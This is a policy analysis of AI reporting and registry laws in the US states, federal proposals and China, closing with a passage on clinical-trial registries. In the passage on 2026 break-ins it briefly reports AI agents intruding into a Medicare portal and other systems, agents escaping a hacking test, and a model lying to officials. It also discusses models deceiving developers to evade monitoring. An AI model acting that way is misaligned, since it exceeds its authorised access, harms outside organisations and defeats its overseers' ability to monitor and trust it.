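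The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry for national defence and demand the information needed to do so. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that Congress had not written the Act to regulate AI models. That would be a strong objection to a licensing scheme, but the order only required companies to report information, and the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey defence suppliers.

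In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports regular. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau about any training run or cluster that met the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

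The follow-up questions were probably the best part of this design. A registry form has the same fields for every company, but an official who read that a model had completed 4 of 40 hacking tasks could have asked how many attempts the model got and whether the developer had also tested an unrestricted version. With so few companies, the bureau could have followed up on every report, provided it had staff who knew what to ask.

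The reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI produced little data. The White House announced in January 2024 that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey that year. The government apparently never published the answers or the number of companies that responded. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted a final rule, so the quarterly reports the rule would have required never began.

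A president could restore the reporting duty without a new law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act. The next president could abolish the duty just as quickly. The Act is therefore at least one option for the Super Intelligence Force, which is reviewing how existing powers could help agencies learn of AI-related breaches.

### What the three state laws require

State legislatures have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without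 adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law.

The California and New York laws both require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. The requirements for these documents are identical, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The laws differ mainly in how fast developers must report incidents and in whether they must register.

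| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate a model at least partly in New York |
| Must developers identify themselves? | No | Yes, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
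| What the public sees | Safety frameworks and transparency reports | The same, plus a list of registered developers |
| What large developers send the state every quarter | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | The same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
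| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle these risks | None in the Act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits added. A large developer will then have to report to three states.

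The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but they can send a short report and amend it later. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that it did. A developer can't delay the deadline by continuing to investigate, as OpenAI did for weeks over Medicare. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Members of the public can also report incidents.

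### New York's registration statement

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs of administering the law. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives the text of the section, which requires the statement to include:

- every name under which the developer does business;
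- the addresses of its main office and each office in New York;
- its owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5%, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more;
- three contacts, the first of whom answers the state's questions.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or any of the information changes materially.

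None of these items describes a model. They would fill little more than the first row of the form in the 2024 registry design by McKernon and colleagues, and would give the state no information about compute, training data, hardware or tests. The safety frameworks and transparency reports give more detail, but each company writes its own, so officials would have to extract the figures before comparing them.

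But the state may be able to ask for more. The section also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act lets the office make rules. On a natural reading, officials could add fields for each model's training compute and the number of chips without new legislation. A developer must also file again when a model changes owner, which would make little sense if the statement could never mention a model. This weakens an objection developers might raise, that the four listed items show what kind of information lawmakers had in mind.

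A developer that fails to register with New York, or leaves false information uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Fines of $1 million to $3 million apply to other failures, such as not reporting an incident or not following one's own safety framework. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) wrongly presents these larger fines as the penalty for not registering. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not say how New York would enforce the registration duty.

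Well-known developers will probably register even though the fine is small, since their customers and rivals can check the published list. The small fine is more of a problem with a little-known developer that wants to avoid attention.

### Who will read the filings

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office will publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the Act.

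A compliance lawyer is a sensible first choice for an office that has to write rules and build a filing system. But he can't be expected to tell from a two-page summary whether a developer tested its model properly. The state had not said how many people would join him. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian account of the announcement, reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for the staff and computer systems needed to carry out the Act. The figure is second-hand, but if it is right, New York has set aside about as much to administer one state law as Congress gives CAISI in a year.

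Developers are supposed to cover these costs. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. If that many registered and split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million to $2 million. Large developers can easily afford this, and the office's budget would depend less on the legislature's willingness to fund it. It also gives the state some room to hire testers at higher salaries.

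For now, New York plans to get much of its technical expertise from a university. In November Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. According to The Paypers, the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. Fingerlakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) says the centre will bring together more than 80 scientists.

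That is almost as many people as the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, but university scientists with other research to do will have less time for testing than full-time testers. The centre will also depend on what developers let it see. Kwon and Casper point out that neither New York nor California has an independent way to verify what companies submit. Reviewers can find vague promises by reading a company's safety framework, but they would need its records or models to find out whether it kept them.

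New York's attorney general, Letitia James, will take companies to court. She announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and ten days later Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reported that the unit was still looking for lawyers. Her office has also publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. The portal helps make up for the RAISE Act's lack of whistleblower provisions, but it can't protect workers from losing their jobs.

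Registration has only just begun. New York opened its portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to file. A list of those that have filed must be published starting that day, so it can't yet be used to identify developers that have failed to register.

### Would these laws have covered the 2026 break-ins?

SB 53 had been in force for more than five months when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal, but the law probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone.

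Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Theft of a model's weights can count, but the Medicare agent broke into somebody else's server rather than stealing weights. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but this means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. An autonomous cyberattack can reach that level, but the Medicare agent's attack fell far short of it.

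The remaining category is deception. According to IRMI, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, because it happened in a test of hacking rather than deception, but someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and did not merely escape. Anthropic's model lied to the State Department and the Philadelphia police, but the definition covers only lies to the developer.

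Legal 500 reports that a few states have sued or are considering suing over AI agents that intruded on other organisations' websites, and that attorneys general have generally relied on broader consumer-protection laws in such cases. Those laws can punish a company after an incident, but they don't require it to report one.

California and New York could fix this by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, whether or not someone gets hurt. Kolt and colleagues' proposal to include near misses would go further. Officials would get many more reports, most of them of little interest, but regulators would want to know about an agent that hacks a system harmlessly before another one causes damage. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but as the laws stand, it may apply to hardly any incidents.

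A wider definition would not by itself have helped Australia. Under the two laws, developers report to the state, and officials may pass the reports on to other government bodies in the United States. Neither law requires a developer to tell an organisation that its model entered the organisation's computers.

### Asking for facts before having the right to ask

Regulators normally first establish that the law covers a company, then demand information, judge whether the company has complied, and penalise it if it hasn't. Kwon and Casper argue that this order doesn't work when a developer never releases its model, because officials need facts such as the model's training compute to show that the law covers the developer, but can't demand those facts until they have shown that it does.

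A company could train a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and have its engineers use it to write code for its next model, without ever having sold anything to the public.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would have to know which developers to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that has not been through its evaluation, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company that used its model only internally could therefore break the law for years without triggering the ban, unless an employee reported it.

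SB 53 requires a frontier AI company with revenue above $500 million to send California a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. Officials would notice if Anthropic stopped sending these summaries, but because California keeps no register of developers, they would not notice if a company they had never heard of sent none.

New York does better, since the company would have to file a statement before it began developing the model there. But from that filing the state would learn the company's name and owners and would not learn that the model existed. The company could also avoid filing by keeping the model out of New York. Using it in a Manhattan office would presumably count as operating it partly in the state, but staff could do that work elsewhere.

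The revenue threshold leaves another gap because it doesn't measure spending. A start-up with $1 billion from investors and no sales could afford two training runs of this size, at the earlier estimate of about $210 million for 10^26 FLOP, but it would not have to register in New York or send quarterly summaries to either state. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to cover companies by their spending on AI would close this gap.

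The abandoned federal scheme would have worked best on the imaginary company. It applied to planned and current training, regardless of the developer's revenue or whether it released the model. It also required owners of large clusters to report them, so officials would have had a second source if the company rented its chips. A company determined to hide could still have reported neither its training nor its cluster, although 100,000 chips are harder to hide than a file of weights.

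This comparison also shows that regulators can find out which companies a law covers without already knowing. A legislature can let officials ask any company whether it has used more than 10^26 FLOP. The Defense Production Act worked this way. A duty to register also applies even if the regulator has never heard of the company. Tax authorities don't know what people earn before they file either, but they get reports from employers and banks, and they can impose fines large enough to deter lying. New York has a duty to register, but its fine is only $1,000 a day and it gets no reports from cloud providers.

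Kwon and Casper's argument is also weaker for companies than for models. Few firms can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and investors, chip suppliers and journalists tend to know who they are. California officials don't need a register to know about OpenAI. But they can't know how many internal models it has or what those models can do, and New York's register doesn't help with that.

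The quarterly summaries are supposed to fill this gap, but they have weaknesses. Both laws require a developer to assess a model before using it "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so the developer can decide when experimental use has become extensive. The state also receives only a summary. In the invented example, the version that engineers use every day completed 14 of the 40 hacking tasks, which is relevant to internal risk. But the developer could write that it had assessed the risk of cyberattacks and found it low. New York penalises certain misleading statements, but officials who have never seen the test result would have trouble recognising one.

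The summaries can also be out of date by the time they arrive. In New York, they are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, so a model that went into use on 2 January 2027 might not appear in the state's files until 30 April. By then the developer may have retrained it many times. For a model that changes every week, officials would learn more from a running log of its versions and uses that they could inspect on request.

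### The fight over federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws on AI, and the Trump administration wants it to. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with it. A president can't cancel a state law by himself; Congress has to override it or a court has to strike it down. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) therefore overstates the order's effect by describing it as "banning states from enforcing their laws".

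The draft Great American AI Act contains such an override, alongside the $100 million a year for CAISI. A coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress in June to reject it. James had earlier joined attorneys general from both parties in opposing federal limits on state AI laws. In mid-November StateScoop still described the proposal as a discussion draft. House Republicans hope to pass an AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

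One of the White House's two arguments against state laws, both made in an email that Spangler quotes, is that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American companies. This is not very convincing for reporting, because California and New York require identical frameworks and a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both deadlines. The argument would be stronger if states began to count training compute differently, or if ten more added their own forms.

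The White House also argues that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. This argument has more merit. A developer won't maintain one safety framework for New York and a worse one for Texas, so New York's choices affect people who never voted for its legislators, and Hochul openly hopes to build a national model. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that the three state laws have already created "a de facto national standard" for reporting by frontier developers. But the standard is mild, because it requires companies to publish and report without letting a state stop a release.

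Supporters of pre-emption could fairly add that the federal government is better placed to do this work, because it has CAISI's testers and the intelligence agencies, while most states have very little. In a survey of state technology officials cited by StateScoop, 75% considered a lack of staff a major challenge in overseeing AI. As a partial remedy, Keshav Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California might then learn of an incident from New York up to 12 days before its own reporting deadline. But sharing reports wouldn't give the other states the staff to interpret them.

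The most important question about federal pre-emption is whether Congress would replace the state duties or only remove them. The US still has no general federal duty to report AI incidents or training runs, so removing the state duties without replacing them would leave officials with less information than they have now. A new federal duty need not cause duplicate reporting, even without pre-emption, because New York's office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to Davis Polk.

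The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from 3 January, which makes it less likely that Congress will override state laws without replacing them with federal ones. Crowell & Moring notes that the new majorities have promised federal AI legislation, but they could still agree to limit state laws in exchange for stronger federal ones. Congress could also weaken state laws without overriding them. Under the confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363, for example, if a developer gave test results to CAISI, New York could not use them against the developer, even if they showed that its filings in New York were misleading.

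## China's registries of algorithms and generative AI services

China had been registering algorithms for more than four years when New York opened its portal for large AI developers in November 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, started in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed or a shopping app. It then extended the system to generative AI, and companies must now register a chatbot before they offer it to the Chinese public.

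Services must file if they have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means they could spread views widely or get people to act together. The test does not consider training compute or a model's skill at hacking or biology, so the registry includes many harmless products. *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis of filings up to April 2025 by the research firm Trivium China, counted ten generative AI tools for the pet sector.

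### Three kinds of entry

The 2022 rules gave a company ten working days after launching a recommendation service to file its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposed to make public. In late 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, images, sound and video) extended this duty to companies that generate content and to those that supply the technology. Baidu filed its ERNIE model in both roles, once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

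In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise, who interviewed several Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, points out that a deadline after the launch suggests officials wanted a record rather than a permit.

Article 17 of the 2023 measures on generative AI, which took effect that August, requires providers to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. In practice, the CAC also set up a second, much tougher procedure alongside the 2022 one. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

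Companies whose apps merely call a model that someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure, registration with the local cyberspace office.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Recommendation and deep-synthesis algorithms | Generative AI services for the public | Apps and features that directly call a filed model |
| Who handles it | CAC, through an online system | Provincial cyberspace offices and the CAC | Local cyberspace offices |
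| How demanding it is | Largely a formality | Documents, then repeated tests before launch | Relies on the model's own filing |
| Entries | 3,234 for deep synthesis alone (April 2025) | 1,245 (31 October 2026) | 955 (31 October 2026) |

One product may need more than one entry. A company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public generally has to file, while one that calls a filed model and only adjusts the prompts usually just has to register. According to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a 2026 legal article, no published rule specifies how much a company can retrain a filed model before it needs its own filing.

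### From application to filing number

A company with a new public chatbot usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing. For the generative AI filing, it then submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts to test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again, possibly several times. Once the CAC is satisfied, it accepts the filing and the service gets a number.

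Bit Wise's sources disagreed on some of this, including whether the company applies or waits for the CAC to ask, and whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents. The review typically takes two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, a study of more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. In February 2026, Beijing's city government said it had cut the average to two months by guiding applicants individually, GMT8 Press reported in *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

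The education company TAL's maths-teaching model, for example, has the number Beijing-MathGPT-20231016, which combines the place, the model's name and what looks like a date. Companies must display the model's name and number prominently in their apps or on the product page, so users can check which filed model an app runs on.

The last stages can take months, as they did for Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Yesky's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports that an official notice on 15 July 2026 listed it among seven newly filed services that run on phones, alongside Huawei's and Samsung's. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Shanghai's cyberspace regulator announced a separate registration for tablets and laptops on 9 November. Alibaba, which helped Apple train a model for China, expected users to get the features in December,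 about five months after the phone filing.

### What companies enter

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. Most were a single page with six short answers. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) found almost no meaningful detail in them. They thought an outsider could essentially have guessed the explanation given by the social network Weibo, for instance, which said it calculates its "hot search" list by adding up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient".

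Officials get more information from the registry than the public does. Sheehan and Du worked out some of the confidential fields from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name every dataset they used to train the algorithm and the source of each, state whether the algorithm processes biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. Outsiders can't tell whether these self-assessments are thorough. Officials do not seem to get the algorithm itself or its code through the registry.

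The public entries for generative AI services also give little detail. They list the service, its owner, province and registry number, and sometimes a brief description. They omit training compute, model size and test results, which the Western registry proposals would collect but share only with officials.

Registry entries also cover families of models rather than individual versions. Qian found that a single "DeepSeek" entry covers both V3 and R1. R1's release in January 2025 surprised AI researchers around the world, but nobody could have learned of it from the registry. The CAC may know more than the public record shows, because it apparently stays in contact with companies after launch.

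### The count, and what inflates it

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for the end of 2024 are the 2025 totals in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) minus that year's additions.

| Date | Generative AI filings | Local registrations |
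|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The June figures come from Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the August ones from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

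New filings rose only slightly over the last three two-month periods, from 120 to 124 to 133, while new local registrations more than tripled, from 68 to 133 to 224. Enforcement is a likely reason for the jump in registrations. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI apps, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. Mondaq reports that officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase, though that figure covers every kind of violation. Some companies had assumed they didn't have to do anything because the model behind their app was already on file.

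ABC Color warns that the filing totals match neither the number of models nor the number of companies. Trivium China found 66 entries for Alibaba and its affiliates in 2025 but only three for DeepSeek. Local governments also pay companies to file. Qian found one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) in dozens of cities, and some companies may have filed mainly to collect them. Cities then cite the totals as evidence of success, as the Beijing Municipal Government does in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Cities that do both have little reason to want slow, sceptical reviews.

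### Who reviews the filings

The CAC is responsible for enforcement, and provincial cyberspace offices do at least some of the work. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not find out which. Officials also rely on the companies, which write self-assessments and submit their own test questions. The state has published detailed technical guidelines for parts of this work.

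Sheehan and Du doubted that the CAC had enough technical expertise of its own. They cited a report of a meeting at which staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The meeting took place in 2022 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the officials who now test chatbots. By 2024, according to one lawyer, the CAC was also struggling to keep up with its workload and was considering a thorough review only for high-risk models. In August that year its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the process and cut companies' costs.

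Checking a chatbot's political content takes much less technical skill than testing whether it can break into a network. An official with an ordinary account can ask about a forbidden subject and see at once whether the answer is acceptable. The CAC may therefore have enough expertise for its main job.

### A licence or a lesson for officials?

Scholars disagree about whether China's system amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say many firms only have to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, since officials can test a model before launch and keep it offline. Sheehan commented on a draft of Bit Wise's article, so the two sources aren't fully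 independent. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filings better.

The government publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside it knows how often the CAC blocks a model. A company can't formally fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again. The news site 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which about 45% had registered. But academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have meant to launch them. If none of those 60 had registered, about 56% of the rest had.

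There is strong evidence that the licence serves censorship. The 2023 measures require providers to respect "core socialist values", the CAC asks for a list of blocked keywords, and every insider Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content would be central to the tests. Sheehan and Du add that the registry lets the government define what counts as a security risk.

They also argued that the registry educated officials, who "didn't know what they didn't know" before it existed. Even from a skeletal entry, the CAC learns that an influential algorithm exists and what it still doesn't know about it, so it can ask for more next time. The CAC's later requests fit this account. In 2022 it asked for datasets and a self-assessment, and by 2024 it also wanted test questions, keyword lists and access to the model. By then the registry had become a "cornerstone" of Chinese AI governance, according to the Carnegie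 Endowment (2024).

The sequence doesn't prove that officials learned anything from the filings. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and alarm about chatbots could explain the tougher demands just as well. Qian and Trivium China studied what companies filed, so their work can't show what officials did with the information. If officials did learn from the filings, they probably became better censors too. Sheehan and Du compare the registry to China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy until the government understood the technology well enough to tighten its control.

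### What the CAC learns about dangerous capabilities

The CAC has not said what its testers look for, so they may check for more than political content. Sheehan and Du noted that a security self-assessment could include misuse of the model. But none of the five documents on Bit Wise's list is specifically about hacking or biological weapons. If a Chinese developer had run the hacking test in the invented report, it might not have had to tell the CAC about either the 4 successes or the 14. Officials testing the public version would be unlikely to find the 14 themselves.

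China's newer incident rules set short deadlines. Since 2025 most network operators have had to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours of learning of it, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. A separate guide for generative AI, from September 2025, lists gross violations of core socialist values and large data leaks as examples of serious incidents. Providers must report these at once if they occur five times in 24 hours, affect more than 10,000 users or might harm society. An agent that broke into another organisation's computers might meet the last condition, but the guide seems to have been written for other problems.

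Bit Wise suggests that the system could become a powerful tool for governing frontier risks. Chinese officials can already keep a public chatbot offline until they have tested it. To govern frontier risks, they would also need specialists, secure places to run hacking tests and versions of the model that don't refuse requests.

### Models the public never uses

The 2023 measures do not apply to research or to services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so a company can give its engineers an internal model without filing it. Qian adds that the registry leaves out military research and overseas services. In practice officials may interpret "public" broadly, and Bit Wise reports hearing of products for business customers that had to go through the process. Even so, a model still in training or testing, like some of those behind the 2026 break-ins, would normally fall outside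 the registry.

Recent changes to the registry have mostly added new kinds of public service. Rules on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026, and the new filings in the CAC's November notice include one such service. Other government bodies have begun to look at earlier stages of development. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other departments proposed a second ethics review, by experts, for some AI research, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. Developers would have to explain such a project to outside experts even if they never released a product.

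The Commerce Ministry separately registers exports of AI technology. In October 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese developer, said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models for open release and licensing abroad, according to Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. The ministry had just proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry may therefore learn about some unreleased models before the CAC does, though its purpose is to keep technology from leaving the country. In July the state planning agency promised to speed up work on a general AI law, according to a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. Such a law could extend the filing requirement to internal models.

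## Clinical trials, aircraft and nuclear plants: how older regulators fared

Nobody outside the Chinese government can tell what officials did with the information in their registries. Some older American industries have much more open records, and researchers, congressional committees and accident investigators have studied them for years.

One of McKernon and colleagues' arguments for a registry of AI models is that registries already work in other industries, including clinical trials. Clinical trials are a good test of this argument because the American registry is public and outsiders have measured how often people follow its rules.

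### A deadline that most trials missed

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials of drugs and devices (the companies, universities or government agencies in charge) to register the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database. Sponsors must also post the results there within a year of the last participant's final measurement for the trial's main outcome. The law exempts the earliest drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices, and some sponsors can get permission to report later.

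The government took ten years to bring in a rule specifying which trials the law covered, and until then people interpreted the law in different ways. The first results under the rule were due in January 2018.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre published the first full check of compliance with the rule, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, in *The Lancet* in 2020. They downloaded the whole registry, which held 316,342 trials on 16 September 2019, and removed trials that the law didn't cover, those whose results were not yet due, and 666 with permission to delay. Of the remaining 4,209 trials, sponsors had reported 1,722 on time (40.9%) and 964 late, and had posted no results for 1,523.

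The share of trials reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4% of its own trials on time. After allowing for differences between trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. (Tripling the odds would raise a 30% chance to about 56%.) However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported. One possible reason is that universities miss the deadline because they are disorganised, while companies that miss it have more often decided not to report.

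A trial with no results in the registry may still have published them elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, some of which the law didn't cover. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 81% had published results somewhere within five years.

Reporting has probably improved a little since 2019. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results in the registry, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. The FDA did its own analysis and may have counted differently from the study. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* provides weaker evidence of improvement. It found that the median time to post results fell from 29 months for trials in 2007 to 10 months for those in 2020. But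 slow trials from 2020 would not have had time to report when the researchers looked, and leaving them out lowers the later median.

### Plenty of reminders and no fines

The FDA can fine a sponsor for every day a trial is overdue. In 2019 the maximum was $12,103 a day, and DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have brought in more than $4 billion by that September. They found no record of any fine. In 2018 an FDA official had told them that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance with the law without having to resort to legal action".

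The FDA first sends a warning, or pre-notice. If that fails, it may send a formal notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days to comply or risk a fine. By April 2026 the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to Columbia Gorge News. It sent two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In July, the agency's public table of notices and penalties still listed no penalties (FDA, *ClinicalTrials.gov*).

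The few formal notices seem to have worked. Acceleron Pharma published trial results for an abandoned cancer drug behind a paywall in 2019, but added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed its main tests, submitted its data within the 30 days. These are only two cases, but they suggest the FDA gave up an effective tool by using it so rarely. In March 2026 it instead sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

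The FDA's restraint can be defended, because its aim is to get the results and fining a university hospital takes money away from research. The government also has other sanctions, such as withholding research grants, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors*. But a sponsor with an embarrassing result can see from the FDA's table that nobody has paid a fine for hiding one. When campaigners petitioned the agency to enforce the law more strictly, it agreed in February 2024 to make its pre-notices public but refused to promise fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

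DeVito and colleagues think compliance will improve only when regulators fine sponsors routinely. They may be right, but their study can't show it because the FDA has never fined sponsors routinely.

### What the registry exposed anyway

ClinicalTrials.gov has been useful despite poor compliance, because sponsors have to state in advance what a trial will measure. Anyone can then compare the plan with the published result.

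Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the data can make a useless drug look good. Suppose a trial measures 20 outcomes and the drug affects none of them. If each has an independent 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The researchers can then claim that they had chosen that outcome as the main one before the trial began.

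Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. They compared each article with the trial's earlier plan, using the registry entry where no fuller plan was available, and found undeclared differences in 58. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and added an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes per trial. Many of the differences may have been innocent. The researchers counted every undeclared difference without judging whether it misled anyone.

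The researchers wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, but the journals published only 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all those they were sent.

Researchers can also change the plan in the registry itself. In a sample of 292 trials at German university hospitals, *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* found that 161 had changed a main outcome after the trial began, 67 of them in a major way. In 41 of the 161, about a quarter, the latest registry entry matched the published article, so the change was visible only in older versions of the entry. A registry that overwrote old entries would have hidden these changes.

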